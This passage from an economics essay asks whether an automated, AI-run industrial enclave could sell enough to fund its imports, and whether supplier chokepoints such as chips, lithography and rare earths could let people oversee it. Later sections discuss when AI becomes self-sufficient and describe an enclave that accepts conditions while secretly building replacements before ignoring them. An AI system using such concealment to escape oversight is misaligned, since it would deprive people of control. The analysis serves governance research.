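The table compares the enclave's sales with world trade in goods, about $25 trillion a year, and with the value added by all the world's manufacturers, about $17 trillion. It leaves out dividends and holds export prices constant.

| Year | Sales needed | Share of world goods trade | Compared with world manufacturing value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 0.004% | 0.006% |
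| 6 | $32 billion | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 9 | $256 billion | 1% | 1.5% |
| 11 | $1.02 trillion | 4% | 6% |
| 13 | $4.1 trillion | 16% | 24% |
| 15 | $16.4 trillion | 66% | 96% |

For the first eight years or so, the enclave would be a minor exporter. Its sales in year 9 would be close to China's total exports of $266 billion in 2001. By year 13 they would be slightly above China's 2025 exports of about $3.8 trillion. The enclave would have to achieve in four years the export growth that took China 24.

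### How strongly buyers respond to lower prices

How far the enclave would have to cut its prices depends on the price elasticity of demand, η. Economists often estimate it for imports from changes in tariffs, because a tariff raises the price buyers pay. But governments sometimes raise tariffs because imports are surging, and the estimates then understate how sensitive buyers are to price.

*The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) avoids this problem by using a World Trade Organization rule. A member has to charge the same basic tariff to all other members, except those with which it has a trade agreement. If the United States changes its tariff on shoes, perhaps because of imports from China, the change also affects small suppliers such as Portugal that had nothing to do with it. The paper compares these suppliers with countries that are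 exempt from the tariff under a trade agreement, such as Mexico.

One estimate, based on data from 183 economies between 1995 and 2018, puts the trade elasticity at 0.76 after one year and about 2 after seven to ten years. The long-run values range from 0.75 to about 5 across types of goods, with leather goods and textiles the highest and optical and precision instruments among the lowest. This is discouraging for an enclave, which would probably have more precision equipment than textiles to sell.

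Studies of recent American tariffs find somewhat higher elasticities. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) estimates 1.39 for the tariffs of 2018–19 and 1.81 for those of 2025, both from changes within a quarter. *The dynamics of the trade elasticity* (Tamberi, 2025) finds that the elasticity for the 2018 tariffs rose from 1.4 to 3.7 within 15 months.

*Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* gives the highest estimate, an elasticity of about 3 in the short run and 14 in the long run, based on American imports from China and Vietnam between 1974 and 2017. It argues that firms respond weakly to a tariff cut they do not expect to last. For two decades, China kept its low American tariffs only through yearly renewals, so building a factory to serve American customers was risky. The paper uses a model of exporting firms to estimate how they would have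 responded to a permanent cut.

| Study | Early elasticity | Long-run elasticity | Growth of export revenue at the long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | 0.76 | about 2 | 0.36 |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 1.39 and 1.81 | – | – |
| Tamberi | 1.4 | 3.7 | 0.51 |
| *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities* | 3 | 14 | 0.65 |

The last column applies the earlier export-revenue formula to an enclave that doubles its exports every year. If the long-run estimate of 14 is right, falling prices would hardly be a problem, but that estimate depends heavily on the model. The argument behind it is still somewhat persuasive for an enclave, because customers would probably expect a price cut that comes from lower costs to last longer than a tariff cut.

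The delay before buyers respond fully is a serious problem for a seller that doubles every year. Suppose the enclave cuts its prices at a steady rate of 0.3 a year. By the estimates of Boehm and colleagues, its sales volume would be growing at about 0.23 a year after one year, 0.37 after five and 0.64 after ten. Revenue would fall at first because volume would grow more slowly than prices fell, and by the time customers had fully adjusted, the enclave would have doubled ten times.

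All these studies measure how buyers switch between suppliers when tariffs change, often by only a few percent. They are a poor guide to what would happen if prices fell by 90 percent, or if the enclave had already displaced its rivals.

### China's exports after 2001

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Its exports grew from $266 billion that year to $1.43 trillion in 2008, about 27 percent a year. They doubled roughly every three years, which is very fast for a large exporter but only a third of the enclave's pace. Prices of American imports from China changed little in the middle of that decade, as Chinese factories took customers from rivals and added new products.

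Many workers in the importing countries lost their jobs. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimate that the United States lost 2 to 2.4 million jobs to Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. The United States did not impose its main tariffs on China until 2018, when China supplied more than a fifth of American imports.

The tariffs greatly reduced direct trade. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal report that China's share of American imports fell from 23 percent in December 2017 to 7 percent in December 2025, and the monthly value of imports from China fell from $45.6 billion to $19.4 billion. Other East Asian countries gained most of the lost sales, and their share rose from about 18.5 to 34.1 percent.

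China's exports to the United States fell by about 20 percent in 2025, but it sold more to other countries, so its total exports rose and its trade surplus reached a record of about $1.2 trillion. An enclave could also redirect its sales if one country shut it out, as long as it was still small compared with the remaining markets. By the 2025 estimate, a 25 percent tariff would reduce its sales in a country by about a third, which would set them back by about seven months if they would otherwise double every year. A tariff of several hundred percent would close the market.

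The United States waited 17 years before imposing broad tariffs on China, but governments would probably react faster to an enclave. They have seen what happened to their factory towns, and the enclave's exports would grow from 1 to 16 percent of world goods trade in four years. An enclave in the United States would face no tariff at home, but American competitors could lobby for taxes or limits on its sales.

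### Solar panels

Solar panels kept attracting new buyers as they got cheaper. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, doubling about every three years for almost half a century. Panels went from powering satellites and remote equipment to competing with coal plants, as each fall in price opened a larger market.

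If lower prices alone explained this growth, η would be ln(100,000)/ln(200), or about 2.2. The true figure is probably lower, because governments subsidized solar power and the world was getting richer. The growth also lowered prices, because manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them.

By 2024, factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, but customers installed only about 600. Prices fell to around 10 cents a watt, and most large manufacturers lost money. Five of the biggest Chinese companies cut about 87,000 jobs that year, nearly a third of their workforce. An enclave facing a similar glut would have few workers to lay off, but it would still lose the income it needed to buy chips and bearings.

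Tariffs on solar panels came much earlier than the broad tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012 and on imports from most other countries in 2018. In 2025 it added duties on panels from four Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had built factories. The European Union limited Chinese imports in 2013 but dropped the limits five years later, because it valued cheap panels more than protecting its few remaining manufacturers. A country that makes nothing similar to the enclave's products might likewise welcome them.

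### Whether people would run out of things to want

One view is that an industrial boom would end early because people soon have enough of any one product. Farming is the usual example. *On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones, who notes that in 2018 a farmer with one combine harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Agriculture was once about half of the American economy and is now a couple of percent, because people did not eat much more as food got cheaper.

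The critic who thought industries were too interconnected to separate similarly argues, in a comment on *The Economy Is a Graph Not a Pipeline*, that people buy a fairly balanced mix of goods and services and will buy only so much more of whatever gets cheaper. Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth* is also skeptical of forecasts of 30 percent growth a year.

The economist Phil Trammell told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that rich people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, he said, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

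Demand can also change direction, as it has in computing. For decades, the number of transistors grew enormously while computing's share of total spending fell, according to research that Patel cites. But an Nvidia H100 processor now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips exist, because AI has created valuable new uses for it.

Binder argues that much demand is unmet even for familiar goods. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. This is a strong argument against an early limit on useful production, but output that doubles every year would grow tenfold in only 3.3 years.

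Binder's argument is weaker when applied to sales, because the people who need the most goods have the least money. Suppose households always spend a third of their income on manufactured goods. If their incomes don't change, they can buy ten times as many goods only if prices fall to a tenth, so the sellers earn no more than before. Even if people would use the goods, as Binder argues, the skeptics can still be right that the enclave could not pay for many more imports by selling them.

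An enclave can also use the robots it doesn't sell to build more factories, whereas a farmer can't turn extra corn into tractors. Weak consumer demand would therefore slow the enclave's growth only by reducing the money it has for imports.

### Who would have the money

A related worry is that workers who lost their jobs to machines could not afford what the machines made. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking with the economist Anton Korinek raised the question of whom the economy is producing for if ordinary people can't afford the output.

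In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas said that total output would shrink only if the owners of capital, who would receive most of the income, decided they had enough and stopped both spending and investing. Imas and Trammell both consider this very unlikely when new technology offers so many things to invest in. But output can grow while many people become poorer, and growth does not guarantee customers for the enclave.

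Every dollar the enclave spends on imports becomes income for someone in the legacy economy. In year 11, it pays its suppliers about $1 trillion, which is enough to buy $1 trillion of the enclave's exports. If those exports are cars, conventional carmakers lose sales and their workers lose wages, while chipmakers and mine owners gain. Total income might change little, but more of it would go to people who already own several cars. They might spend it on land or private schools, and the enclave would have to wait for the money to reach someone who wanted its goods. If they bought shares in the enclave instead, investors rather than customers would be paying for its imports.

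The enclave's owners cannot solve this problem by spending their dividends on its products. The enclave first has to earn that cash from someone else, and their purchases return only what it paid out. The owners add to its income only if they spend wealth they earned elsewhere.

The same is true of transfers funded by taxing the enclave. Suppose a government taxes the enclave $100 million and gives the money to displaced workers, who spend all of it on the enclave's goods. The workers are better off, but the enclave has in effect given away $100 million of goods and has no more money for bearings than before. To increase the enclave's import budget, the government would have to fund the transfers by taxing the legacy economy or borrowing. A tax on the suppliers' profits would work well because it would move money from people with little use for more goods to people who needed them.

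Imas worries that people who live on government checks would depend on whoever is in power. Shares in companies would be safer in that respect, but nobody knows which companies to choose. Either method could support the enclave's sales if the money came from outside the enclave and the recipients spent it on goods.

### Consumer goods, machinery and arms

The next table gives rough sizes for the enclave's possible markets. The last column shows when the enclave's sales would exceed a quarter of each market if it made all its sales there. A quarter is close to China's share of American imports before the main tariffs.

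| Market | Present size per year | First year in which sales exceed a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | $20 trillion | 14 |
| Buildings and equipment | $30 trillion | 14 |
| Arms | $0.7 trillion | 9 |
| All three | $51 trillion | 15 |

Selling in all three markets would gain the enclave only about a year over selling in either of the two large ones. The market sizes are guesses and could be off by perhaps a factor of two, but an error that large would also move the dates by only a year.

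The consumer goods market has the most customers, but their spending grows slowly. An enclave could take sales from existing manufacturers for many years, after which household incomes would limit its sales. It would also meet the most political resistance in this market, because so many voters work for the companies it would displace.

Buildings and equipment are probably a better market in the early years. Firms buy machines to earn or save money, so they may want more as long as their sales grow. During the early boom that Binder expects, machinery would also be scarce and expensive, so the enclave might sell robots at high prices. But a bottling company that can't sell more drinks doesn't need more bottling machines, however cheap they are. In the end, investment in the legacy economy also depends on what consumers and governments will buy.

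Rival enclaves would be an exception, since their demand for machines could also double every year. A robot maker in Texas might sell to an automated mine in Australia for as long as both kept growing. But the mine would have to earn the money for the robots from the legacy economy or raise it from investors. If all the enclaves were short of chips, selling robots to one another would not get them more chips. Some customers would also use the machines to make the same products and compete with the seller.

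Arms are the smallest market, but buyers are less likely to decide they have enough, because each country's needs depend on what its rivals have. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, which could frighten the rival into buying more. In 1943, war production took 40 percent of American output. If governments everywhere spent that share on arms, the market would grow about 60-fold, or six doublings, before they reached the limits of what they could tax or borrow. The enclave might still earn little from it, since a government at war could requisition the weapons or cap their price, and would probably forbid sales to most foreign customers.

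## Dependence on human-made inputs as a means of oversight

As an enclave grows, people outside it might want some control over what it builds, especially if it sells weapons. They may be able to get that control while the enclave still has to buy chips or bearings from them. A supplier could refuse to sell, or its government could refuse to license the exports, unless the enclave admitted inspectors, limited its growth or stayed out of certain industries.

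Suppliers also learn about an enclave from its orders. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish denying an adversary access to a network from gathering information from what passes through it. A gear maker whose orders from an enclave double in six months knows roughly how fast the enclave is growing, even if no one has inspected it.

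### How much a supplier could demand

A buyer will accept a condition only if accepting it is better than losing the supply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, use this limit to define the most that a powerful country can demand from another country or a firm. The loss from going without a part can be much larger than the part's price.

Suppose an enclave cannot grow without a certain part, needs L years to learn to make it, and has a stockpile that would last T years. Being cut off would cost it L − T years of growth. A condition that slows its growth by a fraction c would cost it c × N years of growth over the next N years. If the enclave looks N years ahead, it accepts the condition when

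c < (L − T) / N

With an eight-year horizon, no stockpile and the learning times guessed earlier, the enclave would let a supplier of castings slow its growth by up to 13 percent, a supplier of reducers by up to 38 percent and a supplier of advanced chips by up to 88 percent.

Stockpiles do not last long in an enclave that doubles every year. Enough chips for ten years at the present rate of use would last only three. But even that stockpile would lower the most a chip supplier could demand, from 88 percent to 50 percent.

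Withholding gears would stop the enclave from expanding, but most of its existing machines would keep running until they wore out. Threatening to withhold them is therefore a poor way to stop an enclave from using weapons it has already built. Withholding inputs that the enclave uses up every day would work faster. For example, an enclave with its own chip plant could run out of ultra-pure chemicals within weeks.

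### When the threat would work

To have strong leverage over the enclave, suppliers have to control nearly all of an input. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a country with 95 percent of the supply has far more power than one with 85 percent. Suppose a group of reducer makers stops selling to an enclave that used to buy from everyone, and the remaining makers double their output every year. If the group has 95 percent of the market, the remaining makers need 4.3 years to restore the enclave's old supply, compared with 2.7 years if the group has 85 percent.

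Several suppliers also have to act together. Private companies that agreed to boycott a customer could break competition law, so a government would usually have to organize the refusal. If the enclave and its suppliers were in the same country, export licenses would not help, and the government would need a law that covered domestic sales.

Dependence on a human-made input allows oversight only if the enclave has no quick substitute for it at any stage of the supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same chip plant. For the same reason, a government might need to control only the plant.

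Someone also has to notice when the enclave breaks its promise. Inspectors can count buildings, but they would find it harder to tell whether a machine shop was making tractor parts or gun parts. Finally, the suppliers must be able to afford to lose the sales, or their threat to withhold inputs won't be credible.

### Self-sufficient AI

The leverage ends completely when the enclave needs nothing from people. Cotra's test for this point, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), is whether the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves if every human died. In January 2026 Cotra thought they might pass it within five years and more likely than not would within ten. To pass, the AI systems would have to be running the mines and chip plants already, not just be capable of running them. Cotra doubts that moving from capability to actual operation would take more than a couple of years, because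 AI companies and chipmakers would be in a hurry to automate.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee considers this far too soon. In the Asterisk debate, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's first reason is that robots break. A prototype robot may need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Robot hands are also much less sensitive than human ones. Even after someone builds a robot as capable as a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones. He gives the example of Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't, though the company has grown a lot.

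His second reason is that much industrial knowledge is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

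Lee also expects robots to do 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest. That would still take many people, because they would have to be at each mine or along each cable route. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people.

The delivery robots are weak evidence, since Lee says they earned little, while a chip plant that could expand without scarce specialists would earn a great deal. The argument about the last 1 percent is stronger, but it supports oversight less than it might seem to, because millions of repair workers in dozens of countries could not easily agree on a condition, let alone enforce it. As their number fell, coordinating would become easier, but so would hiring or coercing them, which Cotra worries about once AI needs only a few thousand people. Outside suppliers could therefore lose their leverage while people were still working inside the enclave.

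The leverage would probably fade over several years. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra separates three milestones for an industry:

- adequacy, when machines can just barely keep producing without people;
- parity, when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people;
- supremacy, when output would rise if the people left.

An enclave that had only reached adequacy would survive losing human-made inputs, but its output would collapse, so it would still have good reason to accept conditions on their supply. It would no longer have any reason to accept them once it reached supremacy.

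### Four export restrictions

Countries have tried to use this kind of leverage on one another. The table compares four cases.

| Restriction | Share held | Immediate effect | First way around it | Progress on substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare earths, 2010 | about 97% of mining | some prices rose roughly tenfold within a year | smuggling, almost at once | Japan still bought about 60% from China in 2018 |
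| EUV lithography machines, since 2019 | 100% | China could not buy any | 7-nanometer phone chips made on older machines, after 4 years | a Chinese prototype in 2025, but no working chips from it |
| American AI chips, since 2022 | about 95% of the Chinese market | a ban on the best models | slower, legal models, after 1 month | Nvidia's share fell to about half by 2025 |
| Chinese rare earths, 2025 | over 90% of refining | magnet exports fell by three quarters in two months | retaliation and a deal, after 2 to 3 months | a large American magnet plant due in 2028 |

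### Chips and lithography machines

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a slower model that met the new limits. The government banned that model a year later, so Nvidia designed another, the H20. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. It later permitted sales of the faster H200 in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

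The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Chinese companies also rented banned chips in foreign data centers. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

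The American response in November 2026 is probably the closest precedent for placing conditions on an enclave. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a rule that gives overseas data centers 90 days to obtain American licenses if they supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms. Those that don't may face restrictions on future exports. The government is using the threat of withholding future chips to control how companies use the chips they already have. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies with data centers there.

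It is too early to say whether the rule will work. The previous one failed because nobody enforced it. The Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on global chip sales, but took almost two years to do so. In the meantime, restricted chips worth billions of dollars went to data centers that Chinese AI companies used.

Lithography machines have been much harder to replace. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting some older chipmaking equipment. Chinese chipmakers bought as much as they could before each deadline, so advance notice of the restrictions helped China build a stockpile. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and nearly half in the first half of 2024.

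In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. That would be 11 years after the restriction began. An enclave with many AI engineers might do it faster, but even if it took half as long, an enclave that would otherwise double every year would miss more than five doublings.

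### Rare earths

Rare-earth shipments from China to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol vessels near disputed islands. China denied ordering an embargo, but it had already cut its export quotas for all countries by about 40 percent. Some exporters evaded the quotas by smuggling or selling simple alloys the quotas did not cover.

Japan released the boat's captain within days of the first reports of the stoppage, although it is unclear how much the stoppage influenced that decision. Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and began using less of the metals. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent in eight years. The United States, Japan and the European Union also won a case at the World Trade Organization, and China dropped the quotas in 2015.

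Not every new supplier survived. The American company Molycorp spent more than a billion dollars reopening and modernizing a mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. China still did most of the world's refining, so it could use the same threat again.

In April 2025, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May. The United States retaliated by restricting exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft parts. In the following weeks both sides eased their restrictions, and by August China's magnet exports were higher than a year earlier. China obtained concessions within a few months, while the American plants that might replace its supply were still years away.

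China announced much broader rare earth controls in October 2025 and suspended them a month later, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the license requirements from April 2025 are still in force. They cover dysprosium and terbium, which the best magnets need. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, but still bans exports for American military use.

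The disputes over chips and minerals are now linked. China promised "necessary measures" after the American chip rule of November 2026 (Stan 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). Trump and Xi met again three days after the rule appeared but did not settle the dispute (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Short suspensions let China keep the threat without facing the full consequences of carrying it out, and they give buyers time to stockpile.

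### Dependence in both directions

Suppliers can most easily cut off an enclave when it is small. In the first year of the $10 billion example, the enclave buys $1 billion worth of parts, which the world's suppliers would hardly miss. By year 11 it buys about $1 trillion worth, and refusing to sell to it could cause a recession. But people would have little reason to restrain an enclave when it has $10 billion of equipment, and much more once it has $10 trillion.

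A shortage makes it easier for suppliers to withhold parts, because other customers will buy them. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping even licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The bank Jefferies estimated that the new American rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive did not expect total revenue to suffer, because many other customers were waiting for its newer chips, Technopolis News reported. Early in a boom, when every supplier has customers waiting, an enclave could be in the same position as Nvidia's Chinese customers.

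*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) notes that buying from a potential coercer can make a country safer if stopping the trade would hurt the coercer politically. An enclave could spread its orders across many towns so that thousands of workers and their representatives would oppose a cut-off.

The outside world would also come to need the enclave's goods. If the enclave made most of a country's generators and hospital equipment, it could withhold spare parts, much as China withheld magnets. Customers could protect themselves by keeping some conventional factories open, but they would have to pay more for those factories' products as long as the enclave's were cheaper.

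People could also threaten to stop buying from the enclave, which would leave it short of money for imports. Clayton and colleagues argue that such threats work only if the seller cannot find other buyers. China and India weakened Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas by buying so much of both. An enclave with rich investors would be even less vulnerable.

### Rivals who would keep selling

Suppose five companies each sell an enclave $20 million of reducers a year, and a government asks them to stop until the enclave admits inspectors. If four refuse to sell, the fifth can take all $100 million of business and charge more. Each company would prefer to be the fifth, so the boycott will probably fail unless the government can punish whoever breaks it.

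A government cannot easily punish suppliers in other countries. Binder argues that if one American state restricted robots, the factories would move to the next state, and that if the United States gave up automation but China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. The same competition could undermine conditions on supplies to enclaves. A country that sold freely to enclaves might attract them, and a government with its own enclave might fear that strict conditions would let a rival's enclave grow faster.

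Even a single government can disagree internally. The American Treasury secretary said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted to put a Singapore-based cloud company on a trade blacklist over suspected chip smuggling, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. The company says it obeys the law.

The restrictions on EUV lithography machines show that governments can cooperate when few of them are involved. The only maker, the Dutch company ASML, needs parts from the United States and Germany, so three allied governments can stop a sale. Lithography is probably the best place to attach conditions to an enclave's growth, since no similar group controls copper or ordinary motors.

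### Threats that speed up replacement

Buyers start looking for alternatives as soon as they expect a cut-off. After the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues believe this helps explain why the much harsher financial sanctions of 2022 did less damage than expected. They also used language models to analyze companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by doing more research and development.

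China has refused most deliveries of the H200, a chip it was allowed to buy, according to Technopolis News. A Georgetown researcher quoted in the article thinks the government would rather create demand for Chinese chips. Resuming sales of an input may therefore not restore the seller's leverage, because the buyer has learned that the supply can stop.

An enclave could respond in the same way, in which case the formula for c overstates a supplier's power. It could accept almost any condition while secretly working on a replacement, then ignore the condition once the replacement was ready. If chips took seven years to learn to make, a supplier that imposed conditions in year 4 of that work would have at most three years of leverage left, or none if the enclave had a three-year stockpile. The supplier could forbid the replacement project and inspectors could look for it, but the enclave would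 have more to gain from hiding it than from hiding almost anything else.

Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful countries can keep others dependent for longer by credibly promising to use their power sparingly. A government could, for example, list a few serious breaches that would stop chip sales to an enclave, and let an independent court decide whether one had occurred. The enclave would then have less reason to replace its suppliers quickly. But such a promise would probably work less well on an enclave than on a country, because the enclave has to replace its suppliers anyway to keep growing faster than they do.
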